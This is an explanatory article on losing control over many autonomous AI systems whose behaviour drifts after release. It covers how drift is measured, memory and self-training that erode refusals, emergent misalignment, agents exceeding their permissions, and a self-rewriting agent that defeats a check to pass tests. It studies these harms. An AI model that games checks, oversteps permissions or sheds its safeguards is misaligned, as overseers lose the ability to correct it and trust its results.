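# Loss of control over large numbers of autonomous systems whose behaviour drifts

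## The scenario, the argument and the basic terms

Loss of control over drifting autonomous systems is a possible risk of artificial intelligence (AI). Many machines and programs now act without a person approving each action, and some keep changing after their makers release them. The worry is that thousands of such systems could start behaving in ways nobody chose, and that people would notice too late to correct it. The risk applies to both software and physical robots, including weapons.

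Suppose a delivery firm deploys 5,000 pavement robots of the same design. Inspectors test and approve the design before the launch. The approved behaviour includes halting whenever a person stands within a metre of the robot's path. Each robot learns by recording which routes and manoeuvres saved time, and the fleet pools these records every night. In the second month, one robot stuck at a bus stop rolls slowly forward instead of halting, and the people in the queue step aside. The parcel arrives four minutes early, and the robot records the manoeuvre. By spring, most of the fleet does it, and some robots do it at a fair speed.

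A year after the launch, no robot in the fleet still stops the way the approved design did. No engineer wrote the new behaviour, and no manager asked for it. When complaints come in, technicians restore the original software on two hundred robots, but within a week those robots have learned from the pooled notes to push through queues again. Delivery times have improved every quarter, so the firm is in no hurry to switch off the pooling.

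The robots in this story are autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. An agent is an autonomous system built on an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, to pursue a task over many steps. The baseline is the behaviour that the inspectors measured on their fixed set of tests. Behavioural drift is a lasting change from the baseline that nobody responsible for the system decided on. A population is many systems that run at the same time and share a design, an environment or a means of communication; the delivery robots share all three.

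A system self-modifies when it changes its own memory, instructions, tools, code or model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does). It self-replicates when it makes working copies of itself without human help. The delivery robots modify themselves every day, since adding a note to memory counts, but they never replicate themselves. The behaviour of a population can therefore drift a long way without any self-replication.

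### The argument in six steps

1. **Systems change after release.** They learn, accumulate memory or receive updates, and the tests from before the launch describe them less and less well.
2. **Changes spread or undergo selection.** A new habit passes from one system to others through shared memory, messages or imitation. Or selection does the work: some variants leave more copies than others, or stay in service longer, because of how they behave.
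3. **People lose control over what multiplies.** The systems themselves, or the environment in which they run, settle which variants go on. Evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that multiply with heritable variation, could then undergo Darwinian evolution.
4. **The resulting behaviour harms people.**
5. **Numbers defeat correction.** The people responsible can repair any one system, but not enough of them fast enough.
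6. **Institutions do not act in time.** Companies, armed forces or governments see the change, or could see it, and carry on.

Each step can fail on its own. If step 2 fails, the 5,000 robots each drift in a different direction, and the firm has many small faults to deal with instead of one large one. Step 4 adds the claim that the change in behaviour is dangerous. This needs its own evidence, because some changes are harmless, such as a robot learning to slow down outside schools. The last step concerns people and their incentives, so an engineer could accept the first five and still expect the firm to recall its fleet after the first serious injury, such as a broken hip.

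Step 3 is the one step the argument does not need. In the delivery story, people keep full control over copying. The firm decides how many robots exist, orders each one from a factory and can stop ordering at any time. The pushing still spreads, because the robots adopt one another's habits, which they can do without reproducing. The most natural objection to the whole idea is that machines cannot multiply unless people build them. This is a serious objection to an evolutionary version of the argument, but it does not affect the version that relies on imitation alone.

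Someone who gives each of the six steps an 80 per cent chance, if the earlier ones hold, should give all six together about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). Without step 3, the figure rises to about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent is only an illustration, and the real increase is probably smaller, because people who still control copying can at least stop adding to the population, which makes step 5 harder to establish.

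### Control and loss of control

"Loss of control" has several published definitions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of the most official ones. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 defines it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and there is "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models defines it as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication and self-improvement among the possible causes.

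*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adds reversal to the definition. Under its version, the operator can no longer prevent or contain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The report also summarises the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. The bill's definition is far wider, and seems to cover any AI system that deviates from established rules or operates beyond its intended scope. On that wording, the first robot to drive through a bus queue would count as a loss-of-control scenario, and the term would no longer distinguish a fault from a disaster.

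For populations, an intermediate definition works better. Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible can no longer stop or correct the systems in time to prevent serious harm. Unlike the Safety Report's definition, this one can apply even when a path to regaining control exists. The delivery firm can always regain control by recalling its robots, but if the recall takes three months and a robot pushes someone under a bus in the second, the recall comes too late to prevent that harm.

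The emphasis on time goes back to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may eventually be able to understand every element in the behaviour of any machine they make, but argued that this understanding may come only after the machine has finished its task. Similarly, a driver with working brakes will still hit a wall if the car reaches it before he can react.

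Wiener also distinguished the power to intervene from the information people need to know when to use it. He compared lacking this information to ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles may be sound but send back no signal of the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Drift over a year is more like the factory than the car, because nothing in the factory has to move very fast and the owner fails from late information rather than from a lack of time to turn off the machines.

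Most of these definitions leave open what control itself is, a gap about which Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain at length. Their own answer is that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give four conditions for it:

- the ability to set goals and to reset them later;
- a working control loop, in which someone or something senses the surroundings, decides and intervenes, over and over;
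- requisite variety, an old term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient alignment, so that the goals of the parts agree well enough with one another and with the goals of the whole.

The delivery firm meets the first condition, since its managers can still decide that robots should halt for pedestrians, but it does badly on the rest. Its sensors report delivery times, not distances to people, so the control loop uses the wrong signal. Its technicians can restore 200 robots in a week, but the fleet of 5,000 relearns the habit in the same week. The robots also pursue speed, while the firm wants speed without injuries.

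Chin and colleagues make two further claims. The first is that control comes in degrees and is relative to someone, so the firm may have lost control of the robots while the city, which can ban them from its pavements, has not. The second is that disruption is enough to make people lose control, even if no machine gains it. This happens in the scenario, where no delivery robot is in charge of anything at the end of the year.

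Theory is least developed for large numbers of systems. The EU code refers to "a model" that somebody can or cannot shut down. Barrett and colleagues borrow their method from the engineering of safety-critical systems, where a controller keeps a process within set limits and an accident is a failure of that control. They apply it to one simple arrangement and say that it does not yet cover several agents together, systems that alter their own training, or arrangements with no single controller. A drifting population may have all of these features. It may also be out of control as a whole even though every member has a working off switch, and a definition written for one model and one operator will not cover that case.

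### Superintelligence and misuse

The best-known fear about AI concerns a single, overwhelmingly capable machine. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, and would therefore set off explosive growth in machine intelligence. In the drift argument, people lose control because the robots are numerous and alike, rather than because one system is more intelligent than they are. The robots may be no more intelligent in December than they were in January. Chin and colleagues hold that AI far below superintelligence can behave in ways that cause people to lose varying degrees of control, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time.

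Drift also does not require a system that resists its operators. The International AI Safety Report, as cited by Barrett and colleagues, distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Barrett and colleagues also contrast a quick takeover with a slow accumulation of harms and weaknesses. The delivery fleet is an example of slow, passive loss of control.

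The two worries can still overlap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list "model and behavior drift" as one of seven warning indicators of loss of control, which also include scheming and deception. They use the term for a gradual decay of alignment over successive deployments, and they connect it with systems that rewrite their own architecture or training. A population that drifted towards ever greater ability would also become something like Good's machine, but more slowly. The six steps do not depend on this happening.

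Misuse differs from loss of control because somebody intends the harm. If a firm orders its robots to shove pedestrians and they obey, the firm still controls them. The distinction is less clear when a vandal teaches one robot to shove and the rest of the fleet learns it from pooled notes. The vandal's act is misuse, but catching him would not reverse the spread, and neither he nor the firm may be able to undo it.

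In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that there was hard evidence of malicious use of AI, but not yet of AI's potential for loss of control. They wrote this before OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Origins

In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler put the worry in evolutionary terms in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest types of mechanical life. He predicted that machines would make people their servants and called for every machine to be destroyed, perhaps, as Integral World remarks, with some irony. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) already contains the objection to step 3, that machines reproduce but people make them do so.

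In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine that could reproduce without human help. Surrounded by spare parts in a stockroom, it would follow a program on a tape to assemble a copy of itself, then give the new machine a copy of the tape. He wanted to know how complex a machine must be before its descendants can evolve.

Wiener, who cited Butler, added learning to the argument. Draughts programs of the 1950s could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had fully effective control of them. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules (extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L.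 Samuel Quotes*). Step 1 can be true even if Samuel is right about this. The delivery firm wrote the rule that saves whatever is quicker, and the pushing followed from that rule, but nobody chose the pushing. Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and largely unjustified, but admitted that computers had advanced further than Wiener foresaw in 1952.

Kevin Warwick, a British researcher in cybernetics, set out most of this argument in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that commercial pressure drives automation, that arms races push weapons towards autonomy, and that among machines that modify themselves, those that move towards a "will to survive" are more likely to resist shutdown. According to the book's blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years, which did not happen. Two Russian reviewers, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, objected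 that people could turn other machines against any that rebelled. They assume that the other machines have not drifted in the same way, but machines that share a design and a memory may well have.

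## What behavioural drift is and what it is not

A machine has drifted if its behaviour differs from its earlier behaviour, the difference lasts, and the people responsible for the machine did not decide to make the change. Measuring the difference requires a baseline and a later measurement on the same tests. Tests of the machine can establish the difference and how long it lasts, but not whether anyone authorised it.

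Some writers use "drift" more broadly. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies it to any shift in an agent's behaviour across model updates, prompt changes and safety patches, including shifts the maker wanted. That usage suits product monitoring but is too broad for an argument about loss of control.

### The distance between two sets of responses

Take a system that manages files for an office and should ask permission before it deletes anything. At release, testers put it in 100 situations where a deletion would be useful, and it asks in 98 of them. Six months later they run the same tests, and it asks in 80.

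Such a system may respond differently to the same test on different days, so the testers need to compare probabilities. Write P₀(y|x) for the probability of response y to test x at release, and Pₜ(y|x) for the same probability at time t. Drift at time t is then:

D(t) = the average, over all tests x, of ½ Σ |Pₜ(y|x) − P₀(y|x)|

The sum runs over every possible response y. The factor of one half keeps the result between 0, for no change, and 1, for no response in common. If we treat the 100 tests as trials of one kind of situation with two possible responses, the probability of asking has fallen by 0.18 and the probability of deleting without asking has risen by 0.18. These changes total 0.36, and half of that is 0.18.

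Statisticians call this the total variation distance. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) applies it to streams of data and includes an average over inputs much like the one above, but with data labels in place of a system's responses. A distance of 0.18 means that no outcome, however it is defined, has become more than 18 percentage points more or less likely. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) leaves out the factor of one half, which would give the office system a score of 0.36, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

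Other distances would work. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures how far a model has moved from ordinary human language with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly the penalty for predicting one distribution with another. For the office system, this divergence is about 0.15 in one direction and 0.30 in the other. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) suggests that a distance should be the same in both directions, which is one reason to prefer total variation.

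The formula leaves out duration. If the system fell from 98 to 80 and then recovered to 98, the final distance would be 0, even though the system had moved by 0.36 in total. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) treats elapsed time as critical for telling a drift from a fault. Duration has no natural cut-off, so the testers have to choose one beforehand, such as the same result in three monthly rounds.

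### Chance and other errors of measurement

Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 18. The standard check is a two-proportion test, which pools the results on the assumption that nothing has changed, giving 178 of 200, or 0.89. On that assumption, the gap between two rounds of 100 has a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 × 2/100), or about 0.044. The observed gap of 0.18 is about four times as large (z ≈ 4.1). An unchanged system would produce a gap this big roughly once in 20,000 comparisons.

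This calculation treats the 200 results as independent. If the 100 tests are ten questions in ten wordings each, the answers to each question may change together. In the worst case, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to a hundred, and z drops to about 1.3, which is too low to count as evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore counts all wordings of a question as one unit.

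Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two samples of the same unchanged model. Without one, it is easy to mistake noise for drift, because a distance can't be negative, so random variation can only raise it above zero. A system with a constant 90 per cent chance of asking would show an average distance of about 0.03 between two rounds of 100 tests. Some models are far noisier. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), answers to a short personality questionnaire differed by 0.55 between identical runs of GPT-4.1-mini, but by 4.85 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where purely random answers would have differed by 5.67. Nobody could detect drift in GLM-4.7-Flash with that questionnaire, because the model has no stable baseline.

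An average can also hide drift. If the office system faces 50 equally weighted kinds of test and changes on only one of them, its overall distance is 0.0036. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found the clearest shifts in two of seven dimensions, while the overall score did not change. Webb and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that the distance tends towards 1 as one adds variables because small differences add up. With free text, the distance would reach 1 at once, since a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. The testers therefore have to sort responses into a few categories, such as "asks" and "deletes without asking", and report each kind of test separately.

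Whether drift is visible can also depend on a model's settings. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it about other subjects. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator who turned off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that tests with reasoning on had missed. Kaplan induced these changes on purpose, in only two small models, so the study does not show how common hidden drift is in real products.

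### Changes that resemble drift

**A changed environment.** Suppose the office starts to produce far more temporary files, which the system has always deleted without asking. The log now shows more unapproved deletions, but the system responds to each test as it did before. Webb and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the responses to a given input. The definition requires fixed tests because they hold the inputs constant.

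**A fault present from the start** is not drift. The system may never have asked when a folder name contained Chinese characters, but nobody tested such a name until the spring. Testers can check for this by keeping a copy of the release version and running the new test on that copy and the current version. If the old copy also fails, the behaviour has not drifted. Customers who reach a model through its maker's servers often cannot run this comparison, and Kaplan notes that makers update models under unchanged names.

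Behaviour reported as drift can turn out to be part of an agent's baseline. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that exceed their permissions in multi-step tasks. Over four rounds of runs, each model's rate of overstepping varied very little (a standard deviation below 0.02), and tasks that led to overstepping at least once did so in 83 to 86 per cent of runs on average. Chance is unlikely to explain this consistency. If an agent oversteps nearly every time it starts afresh, it did not drift into doing so, and a better inspection before release could have found the problem.

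**Reward hacking** means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, for example by emptying a folder because the score counts free disk space. It is a mismatch between a score and a purpose, whereas drift is a change over time. A system can hack its reward from the first day without drifting, or it can drift into doing so. The delivery robots that learned to push through queues both drifted and hacked their reward. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) compares the two but adds that drift can arise while the model's weights stay fixed.

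**An attack** is better treated as misuse than as drift, because somebody chose the new behaviour. For example, someone may plant an instruction to stop asking in the system's memory. A literal reading of the definition would include this, because the people responsible for the system did not decide on it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also distinguishes a discrete attack from drift, which may take hundreds or thousands of interactions and look normal at every step. If other systems later pick up the habit in ways the attacker did not plan, that change is drift.

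**An approved update** is not drift. If the office manager decides that the system may delete duplicates without asking, that behaviour becomes part of a new baseline. But an update's unapproved side effects count as drift, even though they arrive all at once. For example, an update meant to improve how the system handles invoices might also make it ask less often before deleting, which the manager did not approve.

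**Genetic drift.** In biology, drift is a change in how common a variant is that comes from chance differences in who leaves offspring, rather than from selection. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) applies this sense to groups of language models that settle on a shared name for something. Drift there comes from random sampling, and it is strongest when the agents are undecided between names and vanishes when each has settled on one. Behavioural drift also includes changes caused by selection, such as the spread of a habit because it saves four minutes per parcel, which a biologist would not call drift.

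### Lost competence and new aims

The office system's drop from 98 to 80 could have two very different explanations. The system may have become unreliable, so that it sometimes fails to follow the rule. Or it may have shifted towards a new aim, such as keeping the disk empty, so that it skips the question whenever asking would interfere with that aim. An "aim" here is whatever the behaviour reliably brings about under varying circumstances, whether or not the system wants anything.

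*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of drift. Procedural drift is the decay of skills, as when an agent stores a convoluted workaround for a simple task and keeps repeating it. Goal drift is a shift away from the original instructions, caused by biases that build up in memory.

The strong form of the argument is that many machines come to push in a direction nobody chose, and only movement towards a new aim supports it. An incompetent machine, such as a delivery robot that brakes late, can hurt people, but its errors have no common direction, it does its job worse, and its owner has a commercial reason to repair it. The robots that pushed through queues, however, were as skilled as before, and their delivery times improved.

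*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers one way to tell the two apart. It splits a model's error into squared bias, a consistent departure from what people intended, and variance, the inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Suppose the testers repeat each of the 100 tests many times and score 1 for asking and 0 for not asking. One version of the system has a 20 per cent chance of skipping the question on every test. Its average squared error is 0.20, made up of 0.04 squared bias and 0.16 variance, so 80 per cent of the error is inconsistency. Another version always skips the question on the same 20 tests and never on the other 80. Its error is also 0.20, but all of it is bias. Both versions ask 80 times in 100 on average, so counting alone cannot distinguish them.

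High bias doesn't prove that a system has a new aim, since it may misread the same 20 file types every time. Testers would have to check what the failed tests have in common. A new aim becomes the better explanation if they all involve a nearly full disk and the system finds another way to free space when deletion is blocked. The instructions may also be at fault. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), some agents showed some drift even though their messages suggested that they were following the assigned goal, and the transcripts suggested that an ambiguous prompt was the cause. Some models that seem to have a new aim may therefore be unsure what their assigned goal is.

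### A system built to learn and a program that never changes

Suppose the makers of the office system built it to learn when people find its questions annoying. After six months it asks in 80 tests instead of 98, and all the questions it has dropped are about screenshots that the staff always let it delete. Whether this is drift depends on what the makers approved. If they wrote down in advance that it could stop asking about screenshots, the change is not drift. If they approved only "learning from experience", they approved a process without specifying its result, so the change counts as drift, although it is harmless. The delivery robots' pushing counts as drift for the same reason.

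Awkwardly, this means that two systems could behave identically and only one would count as having drifted, because of a sentence in a document. Lam and colleagues meet the same difficulty in software that guards an agent's memory. If the software rejects whatever contradicts the existing record, it will also reject a customer's new address. They call separating drift from legitimate updates an open problem. Silence from the people responsible should not count as approval, because a firm could then avoid any finding of drift by not checking its systems.

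The opposite case is a fixed program in a changing world. Webb and colleagues give an example from Australian electricity data, in which the recorded price in Victoria was constant until trial trading between states began on 2 May 1997 and then varied substantially. A trading program written in April and never altered would have given the same responses to the same inputs in June, so its behavioural drift would be zero, even though it might have lost a lot of money.

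Excluding this program from the definition has a drawback. A system with a drift score of zero still does what the inspectors approved, but their tests may no longer resemble its work. The program's owner needs new tests more than a drift alarm. A fixed program cannot acquire new behaviour or pass it on, so it matters little to an argument about how behaviour spreads.

### How fast drift happens

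Two figures for the speed of drift come from simulations, or supposedly do. Rath's paper is the source of the more detailed one. It proposes an Agent Stability Index, a score from 0 to 1 that combines 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Examples of what it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 0.30 | similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs |
| Use of tools | 0.25 | which tools the agents call, and in what order |
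| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | how often agents agree |
| Limits on behaviour | 0.20 | new kinds of error, how often people step in |

The first 20 interactions of each workflow serve as the baseline. The index then covers a moving window of 50 interactions and raises an alarm if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. In the simulations it fell below 0.85, Rath's threshold for detectable drift, after a median of 73 interactions. Workflows that had drifted badly completed 50.6 per cent of tasks successfully, compared with 87.3 per cent for stable ones, and people had to step in about three times as often.

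All these figures come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath's limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services", which could mislead a reader who skipped the methods. The simulation depends on Rath's assumptions about how agents decay, so the median of 73 is better read as a result of those assumptions than as an observation. The finding about human intervention is partly circular, because the index already includes how often people intervene. A fall in completed tasks is mostly a loss of competence. The index could be useful for monitoring real agents, but these results are little support for the strong form of the argument.

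The paper by Lam and colleagues does not support the other figure, even as a rough estimate. Chu writes that they modelled drift as a random diffusion process and that their simulations suggest significant divergence after about 1,000 interactions, which Chu advises treating as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The paper contains no simulation, no diffusion model and no figure of 1,000. It is a conceptual design for safer memory, and its predictions about drift are hypotheses for others to test.

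Lam and colleagues calculate that if each update to an agent's memory adds at most a small error ε, the expected error after T updates is at most T × ε. With an ε of 0.001, chosen only for illustration, this bound reaches 1 after 1,000 updates. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, most would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.03. So the same number of updates could ruin the memory or barely change it, depending on whether the errors share a direction.

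Measurements on real models vary just as much. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested how four of Anthropic's models answered questions about themselves as coding assistants at points in a long programming session. It set the threshold for drift at a score of 0.30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 by the first step. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.04 at the fifth step and 0.68 by the twenty-fifth. Opus 4.1 stayed within 0.24 of zero at every point measured up to step 1,500. A shift within one session may also disappear when the session ends, in which case it would not count as lasting.

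## How the behaviour of a single system changes after release

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its model. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, list four parts that can change after release: the model's weights, the memory, the tools, and the workflow, meaning the arrangement of steps through which the agent works. They treat the agent as the sum of these parts, θ, and describe its history with one equation:

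θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the agent before task i, τᵢ is the record of what it did during the task, and rᵢ is the feedback it received. The function f is the rule that turns this experience into changes to the agent. Designers choose f to improve performance, and the baseline does not appear in the equation. If a change raises the score but makes the agent less careful about something the score does not measure, f will tend to keep it.

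Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They looked for it in all four parts, using models from 2024 and 2025. These are some of their results:

| Part that changed | System | Measure | Before | After | After a partial fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals of 160 requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
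| Weights | Self-trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Refusals of the same 160 requests | 31.3% | 0.6% | – |
| Weights | Self-trained Qwen2.5-7B | Safe responses to 400 harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Weights | Self-trained agent that operates a computer | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Workflow | Coding workflow using Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals of the same 160 requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

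The results for self-made tools have no "before" figure, because an agent cannot reuse a tool it has not yet made.

### Memory and context

A language model responds to all the text it receives, and an agent's memory adds text from earlier tasks. When the agent finishes a task, its software stores a summary. When a similar task arrives, the software gives the model that summary, and the model may then act a little differently from how it would have acted at release, even though its weights have not changed. The software stores the result of this task as well.

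In the first memory experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and drew strategies from them. The researchers then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code, once with no memory and once with the strategies in its context. It refused 159 requests without the memory and 87 with it. By the benchmark's scoring, it produced working malicious code for 1 request without the memory and 33 with it. With the memory, the agent neither refused nor successfully carried out the remaining 40 requests, so the fall in refusals was larger than the rise in harm.

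Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals recovered to 107 of 160. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because they compared an agent with no memory to one with a good deal of extra text, and the extra text might weaken refusals whatever it contains.

In a second experiment, researchers gave seven leading models a memory of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In the customer service cases, the memory might show that refunds had earned high ratings. Given a new request, models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had worked before, against the interests of the customer or the firm, in more than 60 per cent of cases. One medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who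 had been shot. Without the memory, none of the models did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote these 40 cases by hand, so the result shows how models act when given a misleading memory but is little evidence of how often agents form one.

The researchers also let one agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated customer conversations, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then deteriorated sharply. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it favoured refunds. Ten test requests is a small sample, but the logs make it unusually easy to trace the change in policy to the lesson the agent stored after that one refund.

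An agent's context can lose text as well as gain it, because software may condense a long history to save space. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that violations of operators' rules rose from 0 to 30 per cent across seven models after this condensing, although the models still followed rules in the protected system message.

### Further training

Further training changes the weights. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model trains without any examples supplied by people. It invents programming problems and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the solutions, and the model receives rewards for correct answers and for problems of useful difficulty.

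Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen models before and after this process. One 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 18 fewer requests out of 400, a fall of 4.5 percentage points that could easily be chance. But all four models became less safe on all three general safety benchmarks. On the largest benchmark, which has about 21,000 requests, the falls ranged from 5.7 to 9.4 points, far too much for sampling error. When the researchers repeated the training on two of the models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps rather than collapsing suddenly, as it did in the refund agent.

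The problems the models generated for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is so shallow that later training on anything else can weaken it. A short round of extra safety training recovered about 3 of the 4.5 points that the 7-billion-parameter model had lost.

The computer-operating agent in the table, SEAgent, trained on tasks it had recently failed. After training, the share of unsafe tasks it completed rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent, and for phishing websites from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent. Some of the increase could be due to skill, because a more capable agent completes more tasks of every kind, including harmful ones. But the agent had also lost some of its caution. Unsafe intentions, as judged by GPT-4o, rose in most categories, and the trained agent carried out instructions that the original had refused.

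Training that people choose and supervise can also have effects they did not intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. In conversations unrelated to code, it also gave malicious advice and praised the idea of AI ruling over people. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

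*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the most informative control, which used nearly the same code with a different request. When the user asked for vulnerable code for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Insecure code alone therefore does not explain the effect, which seems to depend on the kind of assistant that would write such code without warning anyone.

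Later work supports this reading. A model trained on human writing learns to imitate many characters, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looks for traces of them in the model's internal activity. It reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful training share a small set of activity patterns that were already present before fine-tuning. Removing these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model without fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent. Because the researchers both removed and added the patterns, the results are stronger evidence that the patterns cause misalignment than a correlation would be.

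*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to safety and to the assistant's identity. Adjusting single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers derived from them did, perhaps because a model has to be trained to respond as a villain and not just on text about one.

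The model in Betley's experiment was deliberately trained to write insecure code, so only its broad misbehaviour counts as drift. A firm could cause similar drift by accident. Suppose the office from the previous section fine-tunes its file system on five years of its own technicians' work, and those technicians habitually skipped backups and didn't tell anyone. The manager approved training on office records, but the system could learn general carelessness from them, or something worse. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, because Betley's examples were far more uniform than any real archive.

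### Self-made tools, workflows and code

An agent that writes a small program for one task can save it and reuse it on tasks that nobody had in mind when the agent wrote it. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent writes a tool that removes names and telephone numbers from customer records. The agent later applies it to medical records, where the tool leaves in ages and postcodes that someone could use to identify the patients.

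The researchers ran 25 pairs of tasks of this kind on eight models. The first task gave the agent a reason to make a tool, and in the second the agent used that tool where security mattered. On average the second task ended unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, ranging from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. The tool itself was faulty in about half of these failures, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Reuse does make an error last, but the high rate does not show that the agents got worse over time, because an agent that wrote a fresh program for each task might have made the same errors.

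Agents can also adopt other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to package the projects as tools. The model that refused most often did so 7.3 per cent of the time, rising to 69 per cent when it was told to check for safety first. Planting such code is misuse, but the agent makes the code a permanent part of itself.

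The workflow result is the strangest in the study because the model's own tendencies need not have changed. Software called AFlow tried different arrangements of steps over 20 rounds and kept the one that solved the most programming problems. That workflow generated three separate answers with the model and selected one. On the 160 malicious requests, refusals fell from 58 to 9.

Shao and colleagues found that the selecting step preferred detailed answers, even when the detail was harmful. A refusal contains very little detail, so the selector may rarely choose one. If each of the three attempts refuses with a probability of 0.363, the rate before the change, and the selector picks a refusal only when it has no alternative, the workflow refuses with a probability of 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent. The observed rate was 5.6 per cent. The match may be partly luck, since three attempts at one request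 are not really independent. Still, three attempts and a vote would look like extra care to someone inspecting the workflow.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, goes further and rewrites the agent's own code. It starts with one coding agent and repeats a loop:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
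2. The parent examines records of its own failed tasks and proposes a change to its code.
3. The software applies the change to a copy and tests the copy on programming tasks.
4. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

The system keeps weaker agents because a poor variant may have an excellent descendant. The best agent's score on a benchmark of real software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The underlying language model stayed fixed, so all of the improvement came from changes to the code around it, such as better tools for editing files.

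A side effect that does not lower the test score can pass from parent to copy along with the improvements. Zhang and colleagues also saw one variant score well by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault it was meant to detect. They ran the experiment in an isolated environment with people watching, so it shows how self-written code could change a released product but is not evidence that this has happened.

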